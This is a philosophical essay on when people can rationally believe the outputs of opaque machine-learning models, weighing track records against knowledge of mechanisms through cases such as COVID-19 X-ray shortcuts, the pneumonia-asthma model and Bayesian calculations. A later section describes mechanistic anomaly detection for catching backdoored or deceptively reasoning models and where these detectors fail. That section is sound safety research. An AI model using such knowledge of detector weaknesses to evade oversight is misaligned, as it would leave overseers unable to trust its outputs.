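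Duede's argument is weaker where it moves from uncertainty to lack of justification. He says that scientists can't rely solely on test scores because they "cannot be sure" that they haven't underestimated the risk of error. But a person can rationally believe something, or be 90% confident of it, without being sure. If a hospital had logged every network it tried and found that 19 out of 20 networks with high test scores kept working in new wards, it could be fairly confident in the next high-scoring network without inspecting it. Duede sets aside the general record of deep learning partly because nobody has access to the countless failed attempts to train a reliable model, but this hospital would have a record of its own failures.

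So a test score needs other support, which could be knowledge of the network or more testing. The log helps only because the hospital eventually learns which diagnoses were right, so no such log can exist for questions that nobody can ever check.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then made small adjustments to it because randomness in training can produce a range of models. They audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays.

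They suspected a problem with the data. Few images of the new disease existed, and many training sets took their COVID-19 images and their other images from different sources. The researchers' department, the Allen School (2021), calls this "worst-case confounding", in which a network can succeed by learning to recognise the dataset instead of the disease. Suppose all the COVID-19 images come from hospital A and all the others come from hospital B. A network that recognises hospital A's images will classify every image from both hospitals correctly, including test images it has never seen, but its method will be useless at hospital C.

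DeGrave and colleagues found that their models performed worse on new datasets. They then applied techniques for explaining networks and reported that the models had relied on confounding factors, such as differences in how the images had been taken, rather than on signs of illness.

This case partly supports defenders of track records, since the drop in performance on new data showed that something was wrong before anyone had identified the shortcuts. One remedy that came out of the work was to validate systems on outside data before using them, which amounts to demanding a better track record. But the inspection explained the drop. A doctor who knows that a network responds to how an image was taken can expect it to fail wherever the way images are taken is not linked to the disease, even at hospitals where nobody has tested it.

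### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

In the pneumonia case, more testing of the usual kind would not have helped. In the mid-1990s, a large project studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. (The AUC here measures how well a model ranks patients by their risk of death.)

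One of the other methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent such patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

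A test on held-out patients couldn't have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so predicting a low risk for them improved the model's score. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that a model of this kind is right for actuarial use, such as health insurance, but needs repair before doctors base treatment on it. A person could rationally believe the low-risk prediction as a forecast of what would happen under the usual care, but would be wrong to take it as a forecast for a patient who went home.

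The project's researchers never found the rule inside the neural networks, but they inferred that the networks must have learned it because the readable system had learned it from the same data. They also knew how to fix the networks, for instance by removing the information about asthma and training them again. They rejected the networks because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought of, perhaps one about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one number.

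In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to a dataset from the project with a more accurate kind of readable model. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each of them by 46 features. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus ten terms for pairs of features:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

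Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, fⱼ is the curve that turns this value into a contribution to the risk, β₀ is a constant, and g is a fixed function that relates the sum to a probability. Anyone can look at the curve for age or heart rate and see what that feature contributes. The asthma pattern appeared again in this model, which also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and his co-authors suspect that these patients, too, do better because they receive earlier and more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw any of these terms.

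A tester could also find the asthma pattern in a closed model by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But the tester would have to think of checking asthma, chest pain, and everything else that might be wrong. Readers of the open model can go through its 56 terms, though they still need medical knowledge to recognize that a low risk for asthma patients is odd.

### Thermometers, telescopes and simulations

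People have often relied on instruments they didn't understand, which seems to count against the view that one must know how a model works. Galileo steadily improved his telescopes although nobody at the time could explain how their lenses magnified. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH.

Duede replies that in instruments like these a physical process connects the reading to the world. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, this electron frees others, and together they produce a charge that the device detects. Once people have established the conditions under which such an instrument works, physical law ensures that it will keep working under them. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, will go on expanding at the same rate. A network's output, by contrast, is the value of a mathematical function, which one could in principle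 calculate by hand. The computer's physical processes carry out the calculation, but no physical process ensures that the function fits the disease or molecule in question.

The difference is smaller than Duede suggests. Galileo didn't know the relevant law either. He had his tests, and a reasonable expectation that a lens that magnified distant towers would also magnify the moon. A user of a network also has tests, and knows that its function stays the same, but she lacks a reason to expect this function to fit new cases. The X-ray models consistently relied on the wrong features.

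Computer simulations are a closer comparison because they also calculate. Scientists have no exact solution for the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), so a program approximates it in small steps. Nobody checks every step, but scientists know which equations the program is solving, why the approximation works and when it fails. They know the arithmetic a network performs, but not which principles about the world it relies on or where those principles stop applying.

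Duede doubted in 2022 that networks contain high-level rules that people could understand. He pointed out that most methods of the time showed only how a network responds to particular inputs. Anthropic later found two understandable paths in a network, but only for addition, which is one small task.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

Duede takes his account of what is missing from Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, who separates three things that people might know about a program:

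- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A person can have one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the data on a balloon-borne telescope, and someone who knew only the algorithm and the code would have trouble detecting this.

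Creel wants transparency partly because scientists often have no other way to check a result. Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists have considered using deep learning to sort particle collisions. The detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but 100 of them. If the network discards an interesting collision, nobody can examine it later. Some physicists therefore want to understand the procedure, and have called the prospect of an opaque one "a nightmare".

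Creel thinks partial transparency is enough for many purposes. Google researchers generated the images that a network classified most strongly as dumbbells, and the images included arms. Apparently the network's training images had rarely or never shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. Creel thinks the researchers would probably not have discovered this from the network's successes alone. They didn't need to understand the whole network to learn that it might fail on a dumbbell lying on the floor.

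Another of her examples supports the other side. Cosmologists ran the same model in two widely used software packages and compared the results, which led them to coding errors their colleagues had not known about. They started with a disagreement between outputs, which they could detect without completely understanding either package.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

One solution is to replace a network that nobody can read with a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends this for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distrusts explanations added to a black box afterwards, because they may not accurately describe what it computes.

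Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. The two models had similar false-positive and false-negative rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

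The short model makes it easier to decide whether to believe a prediction. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who reads the short model can see that it leaves this out. The short model also has fewer entries, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks get each of 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). COMPAS is opaque for a different reason than a neural network is. Its owner hasn't published it, and Rudin thinks that people could understand it if they saw it.

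Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Likewise, the readable model in the pneumonia study had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the best opaque method's 0.849.

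Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Data are finite, so many different models will fit them almost equally well. She calls these models the "Rashomon set" and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one that people can understand. She proposes that we pick that one. Duede worries that, because so many models fit the data about equally well, we have picked a bad one without knowing it.

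Rudin's proposal works best when there are a few dozen meaningful features. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they came from. Nobody has written a readable model that answers open-ended questions as well as a large language model does, so someone deciding whether to believe a language model's answer can't follow her advice.

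### Human experts are opaque too

Nobody can follow what happens in a radiologist's brain when she spots a tumour at a glance, and she may not be able to say how she recognised it. If her patients can rationally believe her because she is usually right, it seems arbitrary to demand more from a machine with a better record. Research on prediction formulas strengthens this objection, since it found that experts are often overconfident in their judgment.

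Duede answers that an expert's reliability depends on having good reasons for her claims. Scientists normally present their evidence and reasoning along with their conclusions, and colleagues can evaluate both. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and referees approved the proof. But the mathematician's reputation only gives the physicist reason to think that a good proof exists, and the proof itself justifies the theorem. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". With a network, there is no such person. Even if a network has reasons in some sense, people can only guess at them from how its output changes when they change the input, whereas they can ask the mathematician for hers.

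However, the colleagues are evaluating an argument about mathematics, not a report on the mathematician's brain. A valid proof is just as good if a language model wrote it. So this reply justifies treating the machine differently only when it returns a bare label or number. The machine is then more like the radiologist who simply sees the tumour, and Duede's account doesn't make clear whether anyone should believe her before she can give her reasons.

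A better answer for his side is that people do know something about how radiologists work. They know that a radiologist has studied anatomy, looks at the lungs, and wouldn't diagnose COVID-19 from the style of the image. Many people presumably assumed that the X-ray networks also looked at the lungs, and they were wrong. This knowledge of other humans is rough and easy to overrate, but it is still evidence. If a radiologist and a network scored the same at one hospital, a patient at another hospital would have more reason to believe the radiologist.

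### What Duede proposes, and where opacity does no harm

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but concludes that this requires a new kind of justification, different from those for relying on instruments or experts. He suggests that it may come from research that studies networks through observation and experiment, as scientists study nature. He describes the techniques for this research as promising but not yet robust.

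This leaves him with a problem about the present. In a companion paper, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede gives predicted protein structures as an example of outputs that scientists treat as findings. He also says that nobody has yet established grounds for believing such outputs that go beyond past accuracy and don't appeal to the network's internal logic. If scientists were justified in believing these predictions in 2022, their justification must have come largely from past accuracy.

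He also grants that opacity is irrelevant to whether scientists should believe an output they can verify independently. The companion paper extends this point to cases where a network only suggests where to look.

One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and its signature, a number that belongs to its algebraic description. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, when chance would have given 25%. They then found which three measurements mattered most to the network, formulated a conjecture, discovered counterexamples and revised it. The result was a theorem:

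|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, slope(K) is a new quantity they defined from the three measurements, vol(K) and inj(K) are two other geometric properties, and c is a constant. Anyone who can follow the proof can believe the theorem without knowing that a network was involved.

In the other case, the best existing theory predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of only 0.583, while a network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which geophysicists had not previously considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists could then judge a revised theory by whether it fitted the rest of physics and predicted aftershocks better than the old one, without asking what the network had computed. But someone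 who had to decide tonight whether to believe the network's forecast for her town could not wait for that theory, and would still have to judge how much confidence an AUC of 0.85 justified.

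## The view that the two kinds of reason do different work

The two views so far may each be right about a different question. On this account, a track record measures accuracy within a class of cases, and knowledge of the mechanism helps to show how far that class extends. The predictor's 990 right answers show how accurate it is on questions like the 1,000 that people scored, but not which other questions are like those. Someone who knows how the predictor produces its answers may be able to judge whether it will handle the next question in the same way, and equally well.

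### Friedman's leaves and Hausman's used car

Economists debated this question long before it was asked about neural networks. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Milton Friedman, 1953) defends economics against the complaint that its assumptions are false. Economic theory assumes that firms maximise their profits with full knowledge of costs and demand, but businessmen who answered surveys often described cruder methods. Friedman thought their answers were irrelevant, because he held that the only relevant test of a theory is to compare its predictions with experience, and only its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to cover. He gives the example of predicting where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf works out how to get the most sunlight. Leaves can't calculate, but Friedman sees no reason to reject the hypothesis, since its predictions are correct.

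The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies to this essay in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, which he prints alongside it in his anthology *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman, 2007). He takes Friedman to argue that because a good theory predicts well in its intended field, only its predictions in that field can count for or against it. By the same reasoning, because a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, a buyer who has test-driven one would learn nothing more from a mechanic. The inference fails because a test drive samples only a little of the driving she cares about. Hausman grants that she would have no reason to look under the hood if she could easily check the car's performance for its whole future. She can't, so a mechanic's opinion is useful, especially if she plans to use the car in new circumstances.

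Hausman qualifies this in ways that favour track records. If a friend's old Mustang has run for seven years without trouble, the buyer needs a mechanic less. Some faults don't matter, such as a broken air-conditioner in Alaska. Unlike cars, theories don't wear out, although a generalisation can fail when people don't know its limits. A trained model whose numbers stay fixed resembles a theory in this respect.

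Friedman argued that knowledge of a theory's assumptions can't reveal those limits. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance s, in feet, that a body falls through a vacuum in t seconds, where g is about 32. It works for a ball dropped from a roof, even though the air there is nothing like a vacuum, but fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner and so closer to a vacuum. Friedman concluded that we find out where the formula works by trying it, not by checking how nearly its assumptions hold.

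But someone who knows that air resistance grows with speed can tell, without dropping anything from an aeroplane, that a thousand successes from rooftops won't carry over to a fall from that height. According to the formula, a ball that falls 64 feet reaches 64 feet per second, whereas one that falls 10,000 feet reaches 800 feet per second. Friedman himself mentions that a more general theory lets physicists calculate some of these disturbances. His example shows only that a crude comparison with a vacuum is a poor guide.

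Friedman also did not always follow his own advice. Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* discusses his 1968 criticism of the Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment that was taken to suggest that a government could increase employment by accepting higher inflation. The curve still seemed to be predicting well, but Friedman objected that it left out people's expectations. He argued that once workers came to expect the higher inflation, they would ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs would disappear. He used this claim about the mechanism to argue that the curve's good record would not extend to a policy of permanently higher inflation.

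In a comment on Friedman that also appears in Hausman's anthology, the economist Herbert Simon raised a difficulty closer to the case of the predictor whose answer can't be verified. Nobody has observed whether firms choose the prices and quantities that maximise their profits, because an outside tester would find the best choice as hard to identify as the firms do. If so, the claim that firms maximise profits has no track record of its own. Simon concluded that any support for it must come from true assumptions about how people in firms decide, and he thought the evidence on that point was mostly unfavourable.

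The same argument applies to machine learning, as *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Suppose two models predict house prices equally well. One is a polynomial regression, which fits a smooth curve made from powers of the inputs, and the other sorts houses with a tree of yes-or-no tests. Far from the data, the polynomial may predict enormous values, while the tree will repeat a price it has already given to some group of houses. A buyer who knows only this has good reason to doubt both prices for a mansion three times the size of any house in the data, but she can tell that the tree's price will probably be too low.

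### When knowledge of the mechanism adds nothing

Hausman's remark about checking a car's whole future contains a general argument. One fact "screens off" another from a result if, for anyone who knows the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the result. Suppose a person knows that the predictor is right about 99% of the claims in some class K, that the new claim belongs to K, and nothing that sets this claim apart from the others. Then

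P(right | claim in K, accuracy 99%, mechanism) = P(right | claim in K, accuracy 99%) = 0.99.

If she learns that the predictor relies on well-established physics, she shouldn't become more than 99% confident, because the score already reflects any accuracy gained from the physics. Nor should she become less confident on learning that it relies on a strange set of correlations, provided that she knows its accuracy on K.

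The argument works only if she knows the predictor's accuracy on exactly this class. Suppose that 5% of the questions in K concern compounds of fluorine, and an engineer inspects the predictor and finds that all its errors come from a faulty table of fluorine data. The errors make up 1% of all answers, so the predictor gets a fifth of the fluorine questions wrong and all the others right. Someone who knows this and asks about fluorine should be 80% confident in the answer instead of 99%. Knowing the mechanism has given her a narrower class, and the screening-off argument applies again within it.

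So a defender of track records can say that knowledge of a model's mechanism only ever substitutes for a score we lack. Hausman could accept this, because we nearly always lack that score. The person with the unverifiable answer knows the model's accuracy on 1,000 scored questions, but not whether her own question is similar enough to them for that accuracy to apply.

### An illustration with numbers

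The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let L be the probability that the new claim belongs to the tested class, a the predictor's accuracy on that class, and b its accuracy on other claims. The probability that its answer is right is then

La + (1 − L)b.

Suppose L is 0.6, a is 0.99 and b is 0.5, the accuracy of guessing on yes-or-no questions. The probability of a right answer is then 0.594 + 0.2 = 0.794, well below the 99% one might expect from the record.

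A person might try to improve on this by testing the predictor on many more questions of the same kind, or by waiting for a better version. If a rises to 0.999, the probability rises only to 0.799, and even a perfect predictor (a = 1) would raise it only to 0.8. If she instead inspects the predictor and learns something that raises L from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.941. Inspection can also lower L. If L falls to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.549, even though the track record is unchanged.

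A small increase in a raises the probability by L times its size, and an increase in L raises it by (a − b) times its size. Class membership therefore matters only to the extent that the predictor's accuracy differs inside and outside the class. If b were 0.95, raising L from 0.6 to 0.9 would move the probability only from 0.974 to 0.986, so hiring a mechanic would hardly be worthwhile. For an open question with thousands of possible answers, b could be close to zero, and the starting probability would be about 0.59.

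The formula simplifies in ways that matter. It treats a claim as either inside the class or outside it, whereas likeness comes in degrees. It also doesn't reserve L for mechanism reasons. Testing the predictor on a wider range of questions enlarges the tested class, and that may raise L without anyone looking inside. For a claim that nobody can ever check, though, no test can include the claim itself, and b is usually the number about which people know least. (Evidence about accuracy outside the tested class comes later.)

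Friedman came close to this later in his essay. He wrote that if a theory succeeds with one class of phenomena, we may be more confident that it will succeed with another, but how much more depends on how closely related we judge the classes to be. He thought we base that judgment on experience with other theories that covered similarly diverse phenomena. Hausman would also base it on what we know about the theory's components.

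### Sullivan's link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan accepts that a score needs other support. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that "link uncertainty", rather than a model's complexity or opacity, limits how much scientists can understand by using the model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about.

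Sullivan compares machine-learning models with the toy models that scientists build to explore an idea. In Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, counters of two colours move whenever too few of their neighbours match them. Even if the rule lets counters stay where they are in a local minority, the board often ends up sharply segregated. The model is completely transparent, but it shows only how segregation could arise until someone finds evidence that families in real cities move for such reasons. She thinks that a machine-learning model likewise offers only a "how-possibly" explanation while its link to the phenomenon is uncertain.

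She writes about understanding, but the idea also applies to belief in an output. A network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless could be as opaque as Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces and have the same score. But medical research has established that the look of a mole is connected with cancer, while nothing comparable connects the shape of a face with crime. A person therefore has more reason to expect the mole network's success to continue with new photographs, and can assign it a higher L in the formula. This reason comes from knowledge of skin and requires no knowledge of the network's computation.

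But a network may not use the link that researchers have established, just as the chest X-ray networks did not use the signs of COVID-19 in the lungs. Evidence for a link supports an output only if the model uses that link, and opacity makes this hard to know. Defenders of Sullivan's view can answer that complete transparency isn't necessary. If a tester covers the lungs in every image and the network still predicts the disease, she learns that it doesn't need the signs in the lungs. That experiment, however, is itself a limited examination of the network's inner workings, so opacity matters more than the comparison with toy models suggests.

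In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) questions the comparison itself and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in what people observe without representing what produces them. A formula fitted to a harbour's past tides is an example. People can use it to predict tomorrow's high water without first showing that its terms stand for anything in the sea. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan also notes that machine-learning models start from data instead of from a theory or hypothesis. If Jensen's comparison is the better one, it can be rational to believe a model's output about cases like its data without further evidence for a link. But if the harbour master builds a new breakwater, she has no reason to trust the old formula until she knows whether the breakwater changes the tides.

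### Trusting an answer that has the usual reason behind it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has a more direct proposal for judging whether a single answer resembles the checked ones. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* begins with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that very accurately predicts what the cameras will show. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", getting a model to report information it holds internally.) The model predicts that the diamond will still appear on camera in an hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there, or whether a thief will have left a fake or tampered with the cameras.

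ARC suggests that researchers collect cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. They look for an explanation of how the model's computation leads to its prediction in those cases, which they treat as the "normal reason". They then test whether the same explanation accounts for a new prediction. If the model predicts the same picture because it represents a thief putting a fake in front of the camera, the normal reason no longer applies.

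Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while ARC's version looks for unusual processing. A model may process a strange question in its usual way, or a familiar-looking question in a new way. If the tested class is defined by processing, a claim about an unfamiliar topic could belong to it, provided the model reached the claim through the same internal process as before.

In practice a model may have many reasons for the same prediction, and a few bad ones may be present in the trusted cases. ARC's answer is to be pessimistic. Suppose that three reasons account for 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% of the trusted predictions, and that the researchers think bad reasons could account for up to 1%. The first two reasons together account for more than 99% of the predictions, so they might be the only good ones. The researchers therefore flag any new prediction that depends entirely on the third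 reason. They will sometimes flag a prediction made for a rare but good reason.

ARC itself raises a more serious objection. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the model now predicts that the diamond will stay on camera because a clever new defence will stop a thief. The diamond will be safe, but for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. This matters for belief because people consult a powerful model partly hoping it will find something new. A flag lowers L, but it doesn't show that the answer is false.

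One possible remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its presence explains both the camera image and the plate reading, whether or not there is a thief. A thief who tampers has to deceive each sensor, so the two readings agree for a different reason. Researchers could then accept a new explanation for the readings as long as it depends on the diamond actually being there. ARC described this approach as plausible but postponed most work on it until it had a better account of explanations.

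An answer can also have the usual reason behind it and still be wrong. For example, an X-ray network that relies on the style of an image would process a misleading image from a new hospital in its usual way. The comparison with checked cases therefore helps only if the usual reason was good and will remain good in the new conditions.

### What the detectors have achieved

A detector needs to separate normal from abnormal processing well enough to change L. Suppose, in another invented example, that it passes 95% of answers that belong to the tested class and 20% of those that don't. If L was 0.6 before, the probability that an answer that passes belongs to the class is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.08), or about 0.88. With a and b as before, and if passing tells us nothing else about accuracy, the probability that the answer is right rises from 0.794 to about 0.93. If the detector passed both kinds of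 answer equally often, that probability would stay at 0.794.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on something like the step from checked to unchecked questions. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group (including "Alice") and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (including "Bob"). The detectors learned what normal processing looked like from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with unfamiliar names.

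The best detectors separated the cases almost perfectly on arithmetic, but results on other tasks varied with the task and the model. On questions about city populations, the detectors' average AUC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance. On judging a text's sentiment, the average was close to chance for both models. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On average, the detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, which suggests they were responding to how the model reached its answer and not simply to its mistakes. Some may have responded partly to the names. When Johnston and colleagues added more names to make this harder, most scores fell.

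A newer method does better, at least on abnormal behaviour that researchers planted themselves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. After each change they record how badly the model does on some trusted examples, and how far it departs from its original answer to the new question. If the two answers depend on the same parts of the model, these losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is

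score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)).

Here w stands for the altered parameters, ℓ(z; w) is the loss on the trusted example z, and ℓ(x, ŷ; w) is the loss on the new input x, measured against the model's own original answer ŷ. The method therefore doesn't require the right answer to the new question. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for what the model did.

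Keenan and colleagues mostly tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and a particular trigger sets off. On an image benchmark with seven kinds of attack and four datasets, their method averaged 0.93 on a measure of how well a method stops attacks without harming ordinary performance, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, the method's AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including in models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that read internal activity.

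These are good results for backdoors, but backdoors are unusually easy to distinguish from normal processing. The attacker wants a backdoor to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it tends to depend on parameters that ordinary answers hardly use. Keenan and colleagues rely on this to explain their success. A model that reasons badly about a hard question, however, may be using the same parameters as when it reasons well about an easy one. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary, and they use backdoors because researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively spontaneously.

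ARC has become more cautious. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that nobody has managed to turn the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it studies why models perform well. He also explains that ARC is willing to learn about the natural world from samples but won't simply extrapolate from a model's past behaviour, because the model's parameters, unlike nature, have been heavily optimised to look good to people, and possibly to fool them.

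## How strongly a track record supports belief in an answer

Suppose, however, that the new question comes from the same source as the 1,000 that people scored, so extrapolation is safe. Whether a claim nobody can check could come from that source is a separate problem. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the usual conditions for a model's error rate on a test to reliably predict its error rate in use. The test must be large enough, and the cases in use must follow the same probability distribution as the test cases. These conditions don't specify how large the test must be or which of the model's past answers to count.

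### What 990 right answers out of 1,000 show

Someone with no idea how accurate the predictor is can start by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then sees it get s answers right out of n, her probability that the next answer is right should be

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For 990 correct answers out of 1,000, it gives 991/1,002, or 0.989, almost the same as the raw score of 0.99.

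With a record this long, the starting point hardly matters. A more sceptical person who began as if she had already seen the predictor get 10 answers right and 10 wrong would end at 1,000/1,020, or 98%. The starting point matters a lot when the record is short. After 10 right answers out of 10, the uniform prior gives 11/12, or about 92%, but the sceptic's gives only 20/30, or 67%.

Starting from the uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the predictor's underlying accuracy lies between about 98.2% and 99.5%. This uncertainty does not change the probability that a single answer is correct, because the figure of 0.989 already averages over it. It does matter to someone who needs to be sure that errors are very rare.

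Suppose the predictor had made no errors in n checks. If its true error rate is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. So a thousand checks without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%.

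People would need about 30,000 checks without an error to show in this way that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. At ten minutes per check, that would take an expert 5,000 hours, and a single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 checks. Few models have a record like this on questions that need an expert, so few people can rationally be 99.99% confident in a model's answer because of its record alone.

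These calculations assume that each question is an independent trial. If someone had written 100 questions and worded each one ten ways, the predictor would probably get all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong. A perfect score on the 1,000 would be only slightly stronger evidence than a perfect score on 100, and the upper bound on the error rate would be nearer 3% than 0.3%.

### The easy questions and the hard ones

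A predictor that got 990 of 1,000 questions right might have answered all 900 easy ones correctly but only 90 of the 100 hard ones. If the new question is hard, the relevant figure is 90%, and someone who relies on the overall 99% will think an error is about a tenth as likely as it is.

Choosing between these figures is a case of the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used to argue against reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, a woman looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced her belief belongs to many types, including seeing, identifying a tree, and forming a belief in the afternoon. A reliabilist has to say which type's reliability determines whether the belief is justified. Someone judging a model by its record faces a more practical question,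 because she has to choose which past answers to average.

Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible advice, but narrow classes often contain few cases. Suppose a user asks a hard question about chemistry, and the record contains five of those, all answered correctly. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then 45%, so the five correct answers are only weak evidence that the model is reliable. She can get a better estimate by also using the record on hard questions in general. If she counts that record as ten earlier cases, nine right and one wrong, and adds the five successes in chemistry, her estimate of the model's accuracy is 14/15, or 93%. The more she thinks chemistry differs from other hard subjects, the fewer cases the general record should count for.

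In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a folder of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the documents that contained the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 82.9% of the time. It correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups, but only 66.7% of those that needed five. A credit analyst with a question that needs five look-ups should start from 66.7% when judging how likely the model's answer is to be right.

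She should not be too impressed by the 100% either, because the 24 answers it covers came from only eight questions. Eight independent successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also found that some of his conclusions depended on the program he used to grade the answers.

Nobody has a general rule for deciding which differences between questions matter. The number of steps a question requires plausibly matters, since each step is another chance for error, but nobody would expect the day of the week to matter. These judgments rely on rough ideas about how a model answers questions, so someone who thinks she is relying only on the track record may also be relying on assumptions about the model's inner workings.

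### When true claims are rare

The predictor's "yes" and "no" answers may also differ in reliability, which its overall score doesn't show. Suppose it predicts whether molecules are effective against a disease, and only one in 1,000 is. It classifies 99% of each kind correctly. Out of 100,000 molecules, 100 are effective, and it answers "yes" for 99 of them. It also answers "yes" for 1% of the 99,900 ineffective ones, which is 999. So only 99 of its 1,098 "yes" answers, or 9%, are right, while almost all of its "no" answers are.

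The general rule is that

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of a "yes" if the claim is true ÷ chance of a "yes" if it is false).

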